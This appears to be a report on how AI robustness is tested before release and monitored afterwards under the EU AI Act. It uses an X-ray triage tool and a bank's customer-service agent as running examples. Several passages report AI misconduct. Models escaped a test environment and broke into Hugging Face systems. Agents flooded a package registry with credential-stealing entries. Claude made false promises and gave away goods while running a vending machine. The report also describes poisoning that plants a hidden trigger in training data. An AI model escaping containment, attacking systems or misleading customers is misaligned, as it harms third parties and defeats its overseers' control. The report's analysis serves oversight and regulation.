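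Article 15 applies to the whole system, while many technical tests examine only the model inside it. A model might misread blurred scans, for example, but the software around it could measure the blur first and send those scans to a doctor instead. The system can then be robust even though the model isn't. A draft standard on testing neural networks from the international standards body ISO (2025) allows for this. The tester then measures how reliably the software detects the problem and hands over to a person.

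The European standard on robustness won't settle these questions soon, since DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a German project listing, gives August 2026 as the start date for work on it.

### What a test has to specify

Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, argue that before testing robustness, a provider must decide which aspect of performance should stay stable and which changes it should withstand. A technical report on neural networks instead describes robustness as maintaining performance "under any circumstances". Nobody can test that, and no system would pass; every camera, for example, fails in complete darkness.

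Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, turn this into a claim that an auditor can check. It names the component, the change, the acceptable behaviour and the threshold. For the X-ray tool, with invented figures, two such claims might be:

| | Noisy images | A failed server |
|---|---|---|
| Component | The model alone | The whole system |
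| Change | Random noise as strong as that from the oldest portable scanners | The server running the model stops |
| Acceptable behaviour | The model still flags urgent scans | The software alerts staff and puts every scan in the ordinary queue |
| Threshold | Sensitivity falls by at most 3 percentage points | Within one minute, in all 50 trials |

The right measure of performance depends on which errors do the most harm. Tamponi and colleagues give the example of a filter that picks videos for children, which should rarely let a harmful video through, even if it blocks some harmless ones. A shop that uses software to spot thieves may accept more false alarms to miss fewer thefts.

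Similar products may need different tests. Tamponi and colleagues compare two studies of neural networks that detect disease in medical images. One network looked for kidney cancer in tissue slides, and its researchers tested it with six kinds of deliberate attack, each at three strengths. The other looked for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays. Its researchers trained it on images from a hospital in Shenzhen, China, and tested it on images from the United States. The studies don't show whether the cancer detector would work in another country or whether anyone could trick the tuberculosis detector.

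### Noise, blur and unfamiliar hospitals

Corruption tests imitate problems that arise naturally, such as noise, blur, fog or poor lighting. The tester adds a measured amount of noise to images that the system normally handles, then runs the system on them again. ISO's draft describes two ways to score the result. One compares overall performance before and after the change. The other counts how many individual outputs fail a test, for example by changing when they should not have.

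The two scores can give very different impressions. Suppose a model sorts 920 of 1,000 scans correctly, and 910 after the tester adds noise. Performance has dropped by only 1 percentage point, but the noise may have turned 30 right answers into wrong ones and 20 wrong answers into right ones, changing the model's answer on 50 scans, or 5%. The small drop doesn't show how much the answer for a particular patient depends on noise.

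Counting changed outputs also takes less work, because nobody has to establish the correct diagnosis for each scan. But a model can pass by being consistently wrong, so a provider needs both scores.

The strength of the noise matters as much as its type, since almost any model passes a test with very faint noise. Under ISO's draft, the provider must justify the intensity it chooses. The maker of the X-ray tool could measure noise from real scanners and test up to the highest level it finds. The draft also requires tests of meaningful combinations of disturbances, because a model that handles noise and blur separately may still fail on a scan with both.

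Distribution shift is harder to imitate because a new hospital can differ in its patients, staff and equipment at once. The tester therefore needs images from places that supplied no training data. ISO distinguishes unusual conditions within a system's intended use from conditions outside it. If a speech recogniser is built for the German spoken in Germany, background noise is within its intended use and Austrian German is outside it. Austrian customers can learn from a test on Austrian speakers how well the recogniser is likely to work for them, though running the test doesn't oblige the company to support Austrian German.

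A shift can also happen when the same groups of people use the system in different proportions. Suppose the speech recogniser correctly recognises 95% of men's sentences and 85% of women's. It scores 90% if half the speakers are women, but 87% at a call centre where 80% are women. A provider that tests the system on men and women separately can predict this drop without testing it at the call centre.

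A system can look more robust than it is if its test data resemble its training data too closely. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues discuss the case where images from one patient appear in both the training and test data. The model may then do well partly because it was trained on images of that patient's skin. Splitting the data by patient gives a better estimate of performance on new patients, but it makes it harder to balance the two sets in other ways, such as by camera.

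The tester should also use the hardware that customers will use. A company may develop a model on powerful servers and then convert it for a cheaper chip that rounds numbers more coarsely. The rounding can change some answers, so ISO's draft recommends checking that the converted model still meets the original thresholds.

### The formal definition

Mathematicians define robustness for one input at a time. Let *f* be a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, and let *x* be an input, such as a scan stored as a list of pixel values. The classifier is robust at *x* within radius *r* if

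*f*(*x* + *d*) = *f*(*x*) for every change *d* whose size is at most *r*.

The definition requires the answer to stay the same, whether or not it is correct. By this definition, a program that calls every scan "not urgent" is perfectly robust, even though it is useless. Some changes should alter the answer, such as an edit that adds signs of a collapsed lung. The radius therefore has to be small enough that no change within it alters the correct answer.

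The meaning of the radius depends on how the tester measures the size of a change to the input. For an image, the usual measure, Euclidean distance, squares the change in each pixel, adds up the squares and takes the square root. If the image is 100 by 100 pixels, with brightness running from 0 (black) to 1 (white), turning one black pixel white is a change of size 1, and so is brightening all 10,000 pixels by 0.01. If the tester instead measures the largest change to any single pixel, the first change has size 1 and the second only 0.01.

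A classifier that is robust at one input may not be robust at another. AESIA (2025), Spain's AI regulator, illustrates this in a non-binding guide with a photo of a car that a program should still recognise after a 5-degree rotation. Passing that test shows robustness only for that photo. No classifier with more than one category can be robust at every input, because there are always borderline cases where a tiny change alters the answer. Testers therefore report the share of test inputs at which the classifier was robust.

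AESIA's guide also describes a test for software that detects false reports. The provider takes reports already labelled as true or false, replaces 5% of the words at random and checks how much the results vary. This is a reasonable test of accidental variation, but it covers only a tiny fraction of "every change". A 100-word report with 5 words replaced from a list of 10,000 has more than 10²⁷ possible versions, and random replacement may never produce the few that the software would misclassify.

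### Searching for the worst change

In attack testing, a program searches for a change to each input that makes the classifier fail, rather than changing the input at random. The tester sets a maximum size for the change. Engineers call an input altered in this way an adversarial example. The result of the test is the share of inputs that the classifier still gets right.

Searching for damaging changes to an input can prove that the input is vulnerable, but not that it is safe. Suppose a tester starts with 1,000 scans that a model classifies correctly. One search method finds a damaging change for 100 of them, so the model seems to withstand attacks on 90%. A second method succeeds on 300 scans, including 60 that the first method had already broken. Together the methods have broken 340 scans, so the model withstands attacks on at most 66%, and a third method could lower that figure again.

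A defence that developers test only against a fixed set of attacks can look much stronger than it is. Many attacks make small changes to an input, measure how the model's confidence responds, and continue in the direction that lowers it. A defence may hide this signal without removing the damaging inputs. These attacks then fail and the robustness score rises, but an attacker who knows about the defence can search for those inputs in a different way. A fair test therefore includes people who know how the defence works and have time to design an attack against it. The legal analysis of Article 15 also discusses attackers who adapt.

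The result also depends on what the tester assumes about the attacker. An outsider may only be able to send inputs to the system and see its answers, while someone with a stolen copy of the model can inspect its internal calculations. A model may resist the first attacker but not the second, so testers should report which one they imitated.

CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, a draft European standard on the cybersecurity of AI, has separate clauses on the attacker's knowledge, criteria for passing, and red-team tests, in which a group plays the attacker. It states that it doesn't guarantee protection against all possible attacks. If a technique isn't reasonably attainable, the standard lets a provider use another measure instead, provided it justifies this in its technical file.

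Not every product needs this much attack testing. Tamponi and colleagues consider it crucial for self-driving cars but not necessarily for a model that an epidemiologist uses to forecast the spread of a virus. The provider should still ask who would gain from a wrong answer. Few people may want to fool a tool that sorts X-rays, but many users of a tool that checks insurance claims would profit from fooling it.

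### A mathematical guarantee

Randomised smoothing can prove that no change up to a certain size will alter the answer, whatever search method an attacker uses. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, a 2019 paper, set out the best-known version. It works as follows:

1. The program makes many copies of the input and adds different random noise to each. The strength of the noise, *s*, is its standard deviation.
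2. The classifier labels every copy.
3. The program gives the most common label as its answer.
4. From the votes, the program estimates *p*, the probability that the classifier gives a noisy copy that label.
5. If *p* is above one half, the answer cannot change within this radius:

radius = *s* × inverse-normal(*p*)

The inverse-normal function gives the point on a standard bell curve that has a share *p* of the area under the curve to its left. For *p* = 0.90 this point is about 1.28, so noise of strength 0.25 gives a radius of 0.25 × 1.28, or about 0.32.

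If an attacker shifts the input slightly, the noisy copies of the shifted input look much like those of the original, so the vote can't change much. The proof uses the overlap between the two sets of copies to calculate the worst case. After a shift of 0.16, half the radius, the winning label must still have at least 74% of the vote. At 0.32 its guaranteed share falls to 50%, and beyond that another label could win.

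The program can't calculate *p* exactly, so it uses a cautious lower estimate. Even if 1,000 noisy copies all received the same label, an estimate with a 1-in-1,000 chance of being too high would be about 0.993, giving a radius of about 0.62. Proving a larger radius with the same noise takes more copies, and the system has to repeat the work for every scan.

Stronger noise doesn't necessarily help either. Doubling *s* to 0.50 would double the radius if *p* stayed the same, but noisier images are harder to classify. If *p* fell from 0.90 to 0.74, the radius would still be 0.32.

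The guarantee covers only very small changes. Brightening every pixel in the 100 by 100 pixel image by one step on the usual 256-level grey scale is a change of about 0.39, which is already outside the radius of 0.32. Fog that changed every pixel by 0.2 would be a change of 20, more than 60 times the radius. A new scanner may alter the contrast and sharpness of the whole image. The classifier might still handle fog or the new scanner well, but the proof doesn't show that it would.

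Researchers can prove guarantees for other kinds of change. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) describes smoothing as a way to guarantee robustness under whichever measure of distance the researcher chooses. But the researcher first has to express the change mathematically, which is easy for added noise and hard for a move to a different hospital. A provider with a proof therefore still has to test on images from other hospitals.

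### Poisoned data, leaks and broken parts

An attacker can also interfere while the system is being developed. In data poisoning, the attacker plants misleading examples in the training data, perhaps so that the model ignores emergencies whenever a certain mark appears in the image. In model poisoning, the attacker builds the same kind of flaw into a ready-made component that the developer downloads. Ordinary tests may miss both attacks because the test images don't contain the mark, and the model performs normally without it.

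One way to test for poisoning is to plant harmless fakes in a copy of the training data and see whether the company's checks find them. If the checks catch 45 of 50 fakes, an attacker who planted 50 similar ones could expect about five to get through. The company would then have to find out how much damage those five could do. The 2020 paper also uses smoothing against poisoning. The method guarantees that a prediction would stay the same even if an attacker had changed a certain number of training labels, but the guarantee doesn't cover changes to the images themselves.

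Article 15(5) also mentions confidentiality attacks, in which an outsider uses the system's answers to learn something secret, such as whether a particular patient's scan was in a medical tool's training data. Testers try to extract such information themselves. The draft cybersecurity standard covers these attacks but leaves ordinary computer security to other standards. A company therefore needs to test both the model and its ordinary computer security, because an attacker who guesses an administrator's password can get in without attacking the model.

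Fault injection tests how a system handles the errors and breakdowns that Article 15(4) covers. Engineers deliberately break parts of the system in conditions close to real use and observe how it responds. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) lists fault injection among its robustness checks, along with extreme workloads, spare components that take over after a failure, and a way to hand control to a person.

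Engineers might test the X-ray tool by cutting its network connection, sending it a damaged file or delivering a day's scans in ten minutes. The most dangerous result would be for the tool to stop sorting without warning, since doctors would assume that unflagged scans were less urgent. The software can't prevent every breakdown, but it can warn staff, and the test shows whether it does. AESIA expects a system to stop in a controlled way when its provider can't ensure that it is robust enough.

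### Does robustness cost accuracy?

Making a model more robust can make it less accurate on ordinary inputs, although researchers dispute whether it has to. Tamponi and colleagues report that some model designs handle this trade-off better than others. They also note that batch normalisation, a training technique that rescales values inside the network, improves accuracy but makes some models easier to attack.

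Where a trade-off exists, the better choice depends on how often the difficult inputs occur. Suppose a company has two versions of the X-ray tool:

| Urgent scans flagged | Standard version | Hardened version |
|---|---|---|
| Clear images | 92% | 90% |
| Blurred images | 80% | 88% |
| Hospital with 5% blurred images | 91.4% | 89.9% |
| Hospital with 30% blurred images | 88.4% | 89.4% |

The hardened version is better only where more than 20% of images are blurred. A hospital with good scanners would miss more emergencies by choosing it, even though it is more robust.

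This calculation doesn't work for attacks, because an attacker decides how often they happen. A hospital might receive no altered images for years and then hundreds in a day. The company should instead consider how much harm an attack could do before anyone noticed, and compare that with the steady harm from lower accuracy.

Owotogbe and colleagues recommend that auditors also compare other properties before and after the change, including fairness, privacy and computing cost. For example, hardening a model might reduce its accuracy mainly for a group with few examples in the training data.

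### Who sets the pass mark?

The provider sets the robustness thresholds that a system must meet before release. AESIA's guide tells providers to choose metrics that suit the system's purpose and risks, and its example of software for promoting employees leaves the thresholds to the design team. ISO's draft requires the provider to set and justify the threshold before the assessment, but doesn't suggest a value. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the European standard to be similar, with detailed procedures but few limits.

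Setting the threshold early doesn't stop a company from choosing a lenient one. The company can also engage in risk hacking by picking a flattering metric, a danger raised in the legal analysis of Article 15. If noise reduces the X-ray tool's sensitivity from 92% to 70% while false alarms stay at 5%, overall accuracy drops by just 0.22 percentage points, from 94.97% to 94.75%, because only 1 scan in 100 is urgent. A provider that allows accuracy to fall by up to 1 percentage point would pass a tool that misses 30 of every 100 urgent scans.

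A fixed legal test would prevent this trick and let buyers compare products directly, but companies could train for the test. If the law required X-ray tools to withstand one kind of noise at one strength, a company could add exactly that noise to its training images and pass easily, while blur still caused its tool to miss many emergencies. This could happen without any dishonesty, since engineers naturally work on whatever the law measures.

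Public benchmarks have similar problems. RobustBench lets researchers compare how models handle deliberate attacks, and WILDS does the same for distribution shift. But a model that resists attacks on everyday photographs may do badly on X-rays. Tamponi and colleagues warn that benchmarks can become obsolete within months, and point out that the AI Act doesn't specify what makes a benchmark appropriate or who should maintain it.

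One proposal combines general standards for all AI with more detailed standards for each field that list the changes to test. A regularly updated public collection of methods would supplement both and help small companies that don't know where to start. But new methods in the collection would only be advice until the standards bodies formally adopted them, and those bodies are already behind schedule.

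Regulators could make a fixed test harder to game by keeping the test images secret, like the pedestrian recordings in the taxi example, and by publishing the kinds of change made to the images but not their exact strengths. Providers would then have to prepare for noise, blur and unfamiliar scanners in general. Regulators would need new images regularly, because providers learn something from every result. This would be expensive, so it makes most sense for common uses with serious consequences, such as sorting X-rays. Providers would still have to run their own tests for dangers specific to their product.

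### Checking the provider's tests

An independent audit is another way to limit the provider's discretion. The auditor judges whether the evidence supports the provider's claim, without having to repeat every test. Owotogbe and colleagues drew up 43 requirements for such audits from 74 earlier studies and asked 128 researchers and practitioners to rate them. They added a 44th after respondents pointed out that many systems depend on models, data and services from other companies, which an auditor may not be able to inspect.

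Two of the requirements matter most when the provider has an interest in passing. The auditor should disclose who chose and paid for the audit, and whether the auditor helped build the system. The auditor should also state what they had access to. An auditor who can only send inputs to the X-ray tool could measure its accuracy on noisy scans, but would need the company's internal records to find out that the company had tried eight thresholds before choosing one.

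In the survey, 81% of the ratings were "agree" or "strongly agree". This is weak evidence that the requirements work, because it is easy to agree that an audit should be independent and well documented. Only about 8% of the people invited took part, and nobody has yet tried the full list of requirements in a real audit. A better test would be to give auditors systems with known weaknesses and see whether those who use the list find more of the weaknesses than those who don't.

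## How is robustness checked once a system is in use?

A provider checks a system in use by logging what it does, watching its inputs for changes, comparing its answers with later outcomes and investigating incidents. These checks find frequent failures fairly quickly, but rare failures can go unnoticed for years. The EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to monitor them and report serious incidents, probably from December 2027.

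### Why release tests expire

A robustness test covers one version of a system under particular conditions. As Owotogbe and colleagues point out, its results become less representative when the incoming data, the model or the conditions of use change. At the hospital with the X-ray tool, a new trauma unit could bring in patients with injuries that were rare in the test images, or a new scanner could produce different images. A supplier might update the program that compresses the scans. Attackers might find a trick that nobody knew when the company ran its tests.

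Changes in how users behave are the easiest to overlook. In the earlier example, the tool missed 8 urgent scans a year and doctors caught 6 of them. If the doctors come to trust the tool and read the second list less carefully, they might catch only 4. The number of unnoticed urgent scans would then double from 2 to 4, above the company's limit of 3, even though the software has not changed.

### What each check can miss

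| Check | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | What the system received and answered, and when | Whether the answer was right |
| Input-drift measures | That new data differ from the test data | Failures on data that look normal |
| Delayed outcome checks | Whether answers were right | Cases whose outcome nobody learns |
| Silent trials of updates | How a new version answers on real cases | How people would react to those answers |
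| Field audits | Errors that users didn't notice | Rare errors, unless the sample is very large |
| Incident reports | Harms that somebody noticed | Harms that nobody linked to the system |

Logs make the other checks possible. If the X-ray tool records its software version and the scanner model with every answer, the company can later compare its answers across versions and scanners. Buscemi and colleagues include logs that reveal tampering among their checks. This is sensible because a company under investigation may have a reason to edit its records.

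Banks often measure input drift with the population stability index. The bank sorts applicants into groups. For each group, it multiplies the change in the group's share by the natural logarithm of the new share divided by the old one, and then adds up the results. Suppose 20% of applicants were self-employed when the bank built its loan model, and 40% are now:

(0.4 − 0.2) × ln(0.4/0.2) + (0.6 − 0.8) × ln(0.6/0.8) = 0.14 + 0.06 = 0.20

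By a common rule of thumb, a result below 0.1 is stable and one above 0.25 is a large shift, so this bank should look into the change. But the index doesn't show whether self-employed people default more often. It would also stay at zero if the same kinds of people applied but a recession made all of them more likely to default.

Outcome checks would reveal the effect of the recession only after the borrowers had defaulted. The system can also change the outcome it predicts. If a sepsis alert leads a doctor to give antibiotics early and the patient recovers, the hospital's records may count the alert as a false alarm. An employer that uses a hiring program never learns how the rejected applicants would have performed.

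In a silent trial, the company runs a new version alongside the old one on real cases, without showing anyone the new version's answers. Experts need to examine only the cases where the two versions disagree. If there are 300 of these among 10,000 scans, the experts read those 300 to find out which version is right more often. They won't find urgent scans that both versions miss. Silent trials suit X-rays better than cars, because if the new software would have braked earlier, the surrounding traffic would have reacted differently, and the company can't observe that reaction in a silent trial.

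### What a run without failures proves

If a system has had no failures in *n* independent trials, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/*n* when *n* is large. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If each trial fails with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to *e*⁻ⁿᵖ when *n* is large and *p* is small. The upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. Since *e*⁻³ is about 0.05, *np* is about 3 at the bound.

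The rule explains why field audits rarely establish much about rare errors. An auditor who re-reads 500 random unflagged scans and finds no missed emergency can conclude only that the rate of missed emergencies among unflagged scans is probably below 3/500, or 0.6%. The hospital has about 9,400 unflagged scans a year, so the system could still be missing up to 56 of the year's 100 urgent scans. The auditor would find more errors by re-reading the scans of patients who came back to hospital within a week, but that sample couldn't give an overall miss rate.

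The best-known use of this reasoning concerns self-driving cars. *Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates how far they would have to travel to demonstrate the same death rate as American drivers, which was then 1.09 per 100 million miles. They would need to travel about 275 million miles without a death, a distance equal to 3 divided by the human rate. This would take a fleet of 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Smith (2018) quotes this illustration from the paper in *Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian*, a mailing-list message sent days after the fatal Uber crash in Arizona.

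A fleet as safe as human drivers would usually fail this test, because it would cause three deaths on average over 275 million miles and have a 5% chance of causing none. A fleet with a tenth of the human death rate would have a 74% chance of passing. After a single death, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles.

Showing that the cars are safer than human drivers takes even more driving. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites an estimate by RAND, the research organisation where Kalra and Paddock worked, that it would take 5 billion miles to show a 20% improvement. Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 55 deaths and the safer cars about 44, a difference just large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance.

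The trials also have to be independent. The blog Driverless Future objects to counting deaths because one crash can kill several people. Counting fatal crashes instead raises the required distance from 275 to 291 million miles. A more serious problem is that all the miles might come from sunny streets in one city, and even a very large number of those would show little about driving in snow.

A software update weakens the inference because a different system drove the earlier miles. In the month after an update, the 100 cars would cover about 1.8 million miles. If nobody died, the upper bound for the new version alone would be about 164 deaths per 100 million miles, or 150 times the human rate. The company can count the earlier miles only with other evidence that the update didn't make the cars more dangerous. The case for counting them is reasonable if the update changes only how the cars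 park, but weak if it replaces the model that detects pedestrians.

Companies can get answers sooner by measuring more frequent events. Waymo's study of 56.7 million miles was large enough to give a result for crashes with serious injuries. But even zero deaths over that distance would not have ruled out a death rate nearly five times that of human drivers.

### How soon would anyone notice a worse X-ray tool?

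Some failures are frequent enough to count. After the hospital bought its new scanner, the tool's sensitivity fell from 92% to 85%. Suppose the company accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall of this size. The number of urgent cases it needs is

*n* = [(1.645 × √(0.92 × 0.08) + 0.842 × √(0.85 × 0.15)) / (0.92 − 0.85)]² ≈ 114

The figures 1.645 and 0.842 are the bell-curve values for the 5% and the 80%. In 114 urgent cases, the company would expect about 9 misses at the old sensitivity and 17 at the new one, so it would set its alarm at about 14 misses.

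At 100 urgent scans a year, the company would need nearly 14 months to collect 114. It could detect a fall to 70% after roughly 15 cases, or about two months. The company could test every month instead of waiting, but with 12 separate tests a year, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 46%, so it would need a stricter threshold for each test.

Pooling results from several hospitals helps if the hospitals share the problem. Ten hospitals with the new scanner would collect 114 urgent cases in about six weeks. But if only one of the ten had the scanner, the pooled sensitivity would fall only from 92% to 91.3%, and detecting that drop would take about 9,500 cases, or more than nine years. The company should therefore pool its results by scanner model, which it can do only if the logs record the model.

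Monitoring the inputs is faster because it uses every scan, not only the urgent ones. If images from the new scanner are brighter by half a standard deviation on average, the company could detect this with the same error rates in about 25 scans, roughly a day's worth at the hospital. An even simpler check is for the software to read the scanner's model name from the image file and send an alert when the name is unfamiliar.

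The tool might handle brighter images well, so neither check shows that sensitivity has fallen. But the checks give the company a reason to put unflagged scans from the new machine on the doctors' second list while it collects urgent cases from other hospitals. Waiting for certainty could leave urgent patients in the ordinary queue for a year, whereas a false alarm would give the doctors some extra reading.

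### What the AI Act requires after release

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring by the provider and the deployer. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that logs for remote biometric identification must include, among other things, when each use began and ended and who verified the result.

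Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law provides otherwise. Six months would be too short for the X-ray tool, which needs 14 months of cases from one hospital, and for a loan model that predicts defaults over a year. A provider should therefore plan its monitoring first and then set the storage period to match.

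Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance "actively and systematically", rather than wait for complaints, under a written plan that forms part of the technical file. Deployers must also monitor the system and pass relevant information to the provider. If a hospital has reason to believe that the tool presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must tell the provider and the authority and stop using the tool. As the X-ray example showed, switching off a weakened tool can leave more urgent scans waiting.

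Article 73 covers serious incidents. These are incidents or malfunctions that directly or indirectly lead to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The provider must report as soon as it establishes that the system caused the incident or probably did. The latest deadlines run from when the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident:

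| Incident | Latest deadline |
|---|---|
| Most serious incidents | 15 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |

The provider can send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, but it must not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause without first telling the authorities. Under Article 73, makers of medical devices report only breaches of fundamental rights, because device law has its own reporting rules. If the X-ray tool worked so badly for women that it broke the law, its maker would report that under the AI Act, but it would report a missed collapsed lung under device law.

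Sources disagree about when Articles 72 and 73 begin to apply. The 2026 amendment postponed parts of the Act, including Article 12, but not these two articles. Digital Policy Alert therefore gives 2 August 2026 for systems in regulated products, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives the same date for incident reporting in general. In its *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, instead gives 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products. The later dates make more sense because the amendment also postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk.

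The guidance is also late. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) announced a draft in September 2025, and Latvijas Banka still lists it as a draft. Guidance on monitoring plans is due by 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk duties begin. It will include a voluntary template instead of the compulsory one the Act originally required. According to the EU's amending regulation, this lets providers tailor monitoring to their organisations. However, authorities will find it harder to compare providers that measure different things.

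### When a change calls for a new assessment

A substantial modification, which requires a new conformity assessment, is a change that the provider did not plan in the original assessment and that affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. For the X-ray tool, the rule works out as follows:

| Change | New assessment? |
|---|---|
| The hospital buys a new scanner | No, because the tool is the same, but the provider must correct or withdraw it if it no longer meets the requirements |
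| The provider retrains the model as the original file described | No, much as under the FDA's change control plans |
| The provider installs a different model that it had not planned | Yes, if this affects compliance |
| The provider offers the tool for children | Yes, because this alters its intended purpose |

Under the third row, the provider is the first to judge whether a change affects compliance, and it would save time and money by deciding that it doesn't. Small updates can also add up. If five updates each lower sensitivity by one percentage point, the tool falls from 92% to 87%. Detecting a one-point fall takes about 4,700 urgent cases, so each update could easily pass a test against the version before it. Detecting the full five-point fall takes only about 210, so the provider should compare every update with the version it originally assessed.

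A customer can also trigger the rule. If a hospital retrains the tool on its own scans and this amounts to a substantial modification, the hospital becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties. The original company must then give the hospital its technical documents, information about the tool's known weaknesses and access for testing. Few hospitals could carry out a provider's duties, so most would be wiser to ask the company to retrain the tool.

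### Incidents that nobody reports

A low number of incident reports doesn't necessarily mean that a system is safe. A missed collapsed lung can look like an ordinary delay, and the doctor who finds it may not know that software put the scan in the slow queue. A count of reports also lacks a denominator, the number of times people used the system. Suppose two companies sell similar products:

| | Product A | Product B |
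|---|---|---|
| Reported incidents | 20 | 2 |
| Uses | 10 million | 100,000 |
| Reported incidents per million uses | 2 | 20 |
| Share of incidents that users report | 80% | 10% |
| Actual incidents per million uses | 2.5 | 200 |

Product B has a tenth of the reports but fails 80 times as often. Article 73 doesn't mention the number of uses, but authorities can request the provider's logs, which may contain it. The share of failures that users report is harder to find, but an authority could estimate it by comparing two sources. If hospitals report 20 missed emergencies and an audit of patient records finds 15, including 5 of those 20, then the hospitals reported a third of the audit's cases. If they also reported a third of all cases, the true number is about 60. The true number is probably higher, because obvious cases tend to turn up in both sources.

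Companies may also decide that the law doesn't require a report. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into some of the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI told the Commission's AI Office. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, OpenAI had not reported a May incident in which its agents flooded a software package registry with hundreds of entries, some designed to steal users' credentials. OpenAI also hasn't said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal.

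A separate duty for the most capable general-purpose models covers these cases, but it uses the same definition of "serious incident". That definition fits the cases poorly because nobody was physically hurt and "property" seems to mean physical objects. The Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches but do not bind companies or courts. LawAI finds a similar gap in California, where a developer must report a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or injury.

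LawAI recommends making companies report some near misses, which would warn regulators before anyone is hurt. It also suggests protecting companies from penalties when they report, as aviation does. The protection should cover the act of reporting and not the underlying failure, or a company could escape the consequences of poor risk management by reporting it. Requiring reports of specific observable events, such as a model getting around its developer's controls, would leave companies less room to decide that an event didn't count.

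### Can regulators test systems themselves?

Regulators could rely less on reports if they ran their own tests. Article 74 of the AI Act lets market surveillance authorities obtain full access to a high-risk system's documentation and to its training, validation and test data. They can demand the source code only if they need it to assess compliance and have exhausted other methods or found them insufficient. General EU product law also lets them buy products under a false identity. This is useful because a company that recognises the regulator's tests can make its product behave better during them, as Volkswagen did with its diesel cars.

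Access to the company's data lets an authority check whether the company reported its results honestly, but not how well the tool works in hospitals the company never sampled. The Michigan researchers found the weakness in Epic's sepsis model because they had their own patient records. With 600 urgent scans from hospitals that supplied no training data, an authority could measure an X-ray tool's sensitivity to within about 2 percentage points. Testing every competing product on the same scans would cost less than making each provider assemble a separate collection.

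Regulators vary in how much testing they do themselves. NHTSA tested the automatic braking of 2025 cars itself, while in the MHRA's AI Airlock the companies did all the testing. *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026) reports that, after the hacking incidents of 2026, Commission officials called on developers to have tools that monitor their systems for security risks. By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Questioning companies takes less work than testing their systems, but it relies on the companies' own answers.

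Money and staff are the main limits on these checks. The Act requires member states to give their authorities enough of both, including people with an in-depth understanding of AI, but many countries were late even to set up the authorities. The AI Office can appoint outside experts for the systems it supervises and recover its costs from companies that broke the rules. A national authority with a small budget could start with one common product, such as X-ray triage software, and buy each version as an ordinary customer would.

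## Does the approach work for chatbots and agents built on general-purpose models?

Risk management works only partly for these systems, because several companies share control of the product. A company that builds a chatbot on another company's model can limit what the chatbot does and test its answers. But it can't examine how the maker trained the model, and the maker may change the model later. The EU has given model makers separate duties, and a voluntary code supplies much of the detail. In December 2026, Britain and the United States had only proposals for national laws.

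### What changes with a general-purpose model

Suppose a software company builds a customer-service agent and sells it to a bank. An agent is an AI system that takes actions towards a goal with little supervision. This one answers questions, freezes lost cards and refunds fees. It runs on a large language model that the software company rents from the model's maker.

The X-ray tool in the earlier example receives only chest X-rays, but the bank's customers can type anything, so the software company can't list every input in advance. The risk also depends on what people use the agent for. *Regulating Multifunctionality* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) gives the example of a restaurant that uses a model to take orders. That use seems harmless, but if the restaurant also lets the model answer questions about allergies, a wrong answer could kill someone.

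They compare such models to a Swiss army knife, whose maker can't foresee every use. The maker of the bank's model may test whether it helps people build weapons, but is unlikely to test whether it explains this bank's overdraft charges correctly. The software company has to test that, and retest it whenever the maker updates the model. Because the company has only the model's answers to work from, it can't find out whether the training data contained outdated banking rules, or whether the model does well on the test questions because they were in that data.

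A control outside the model avoids these problems. Suppose the payment software allows each customer only one £50 refund a year. If 2,000 customers trick the agent, the bank loses at most £100,000 a year, whichever model the agent runs on.

Such controls limit an agent's actions better than its statements. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic let its model Claude run an office vending machine. Claude sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them. A later version, at the offices of the *Wall Street Journal*, lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. A minimum price in the payment software would have prevented much of this. But Claude also offered to deliver products in person, and a minimum price doesn't stop false promises. If the bank's agent wrongly tells a customer that the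 bank has approved a mortgage, it can do serious harm without moving any money.

### Who is responsible for the bank's agent?

Ordinary customer service is not on the AI Act's high-risk list, so the main duty at first is to tell customers that they are dealing with AI. The list does include systems that assess whether a person is creditworthy. Under Article 25, a company that changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk becomes its provider. If the bank started using the agent to decide who gets a loan, it would become the provider and, from December 2027, have the same duties as the maker of the hiring program.

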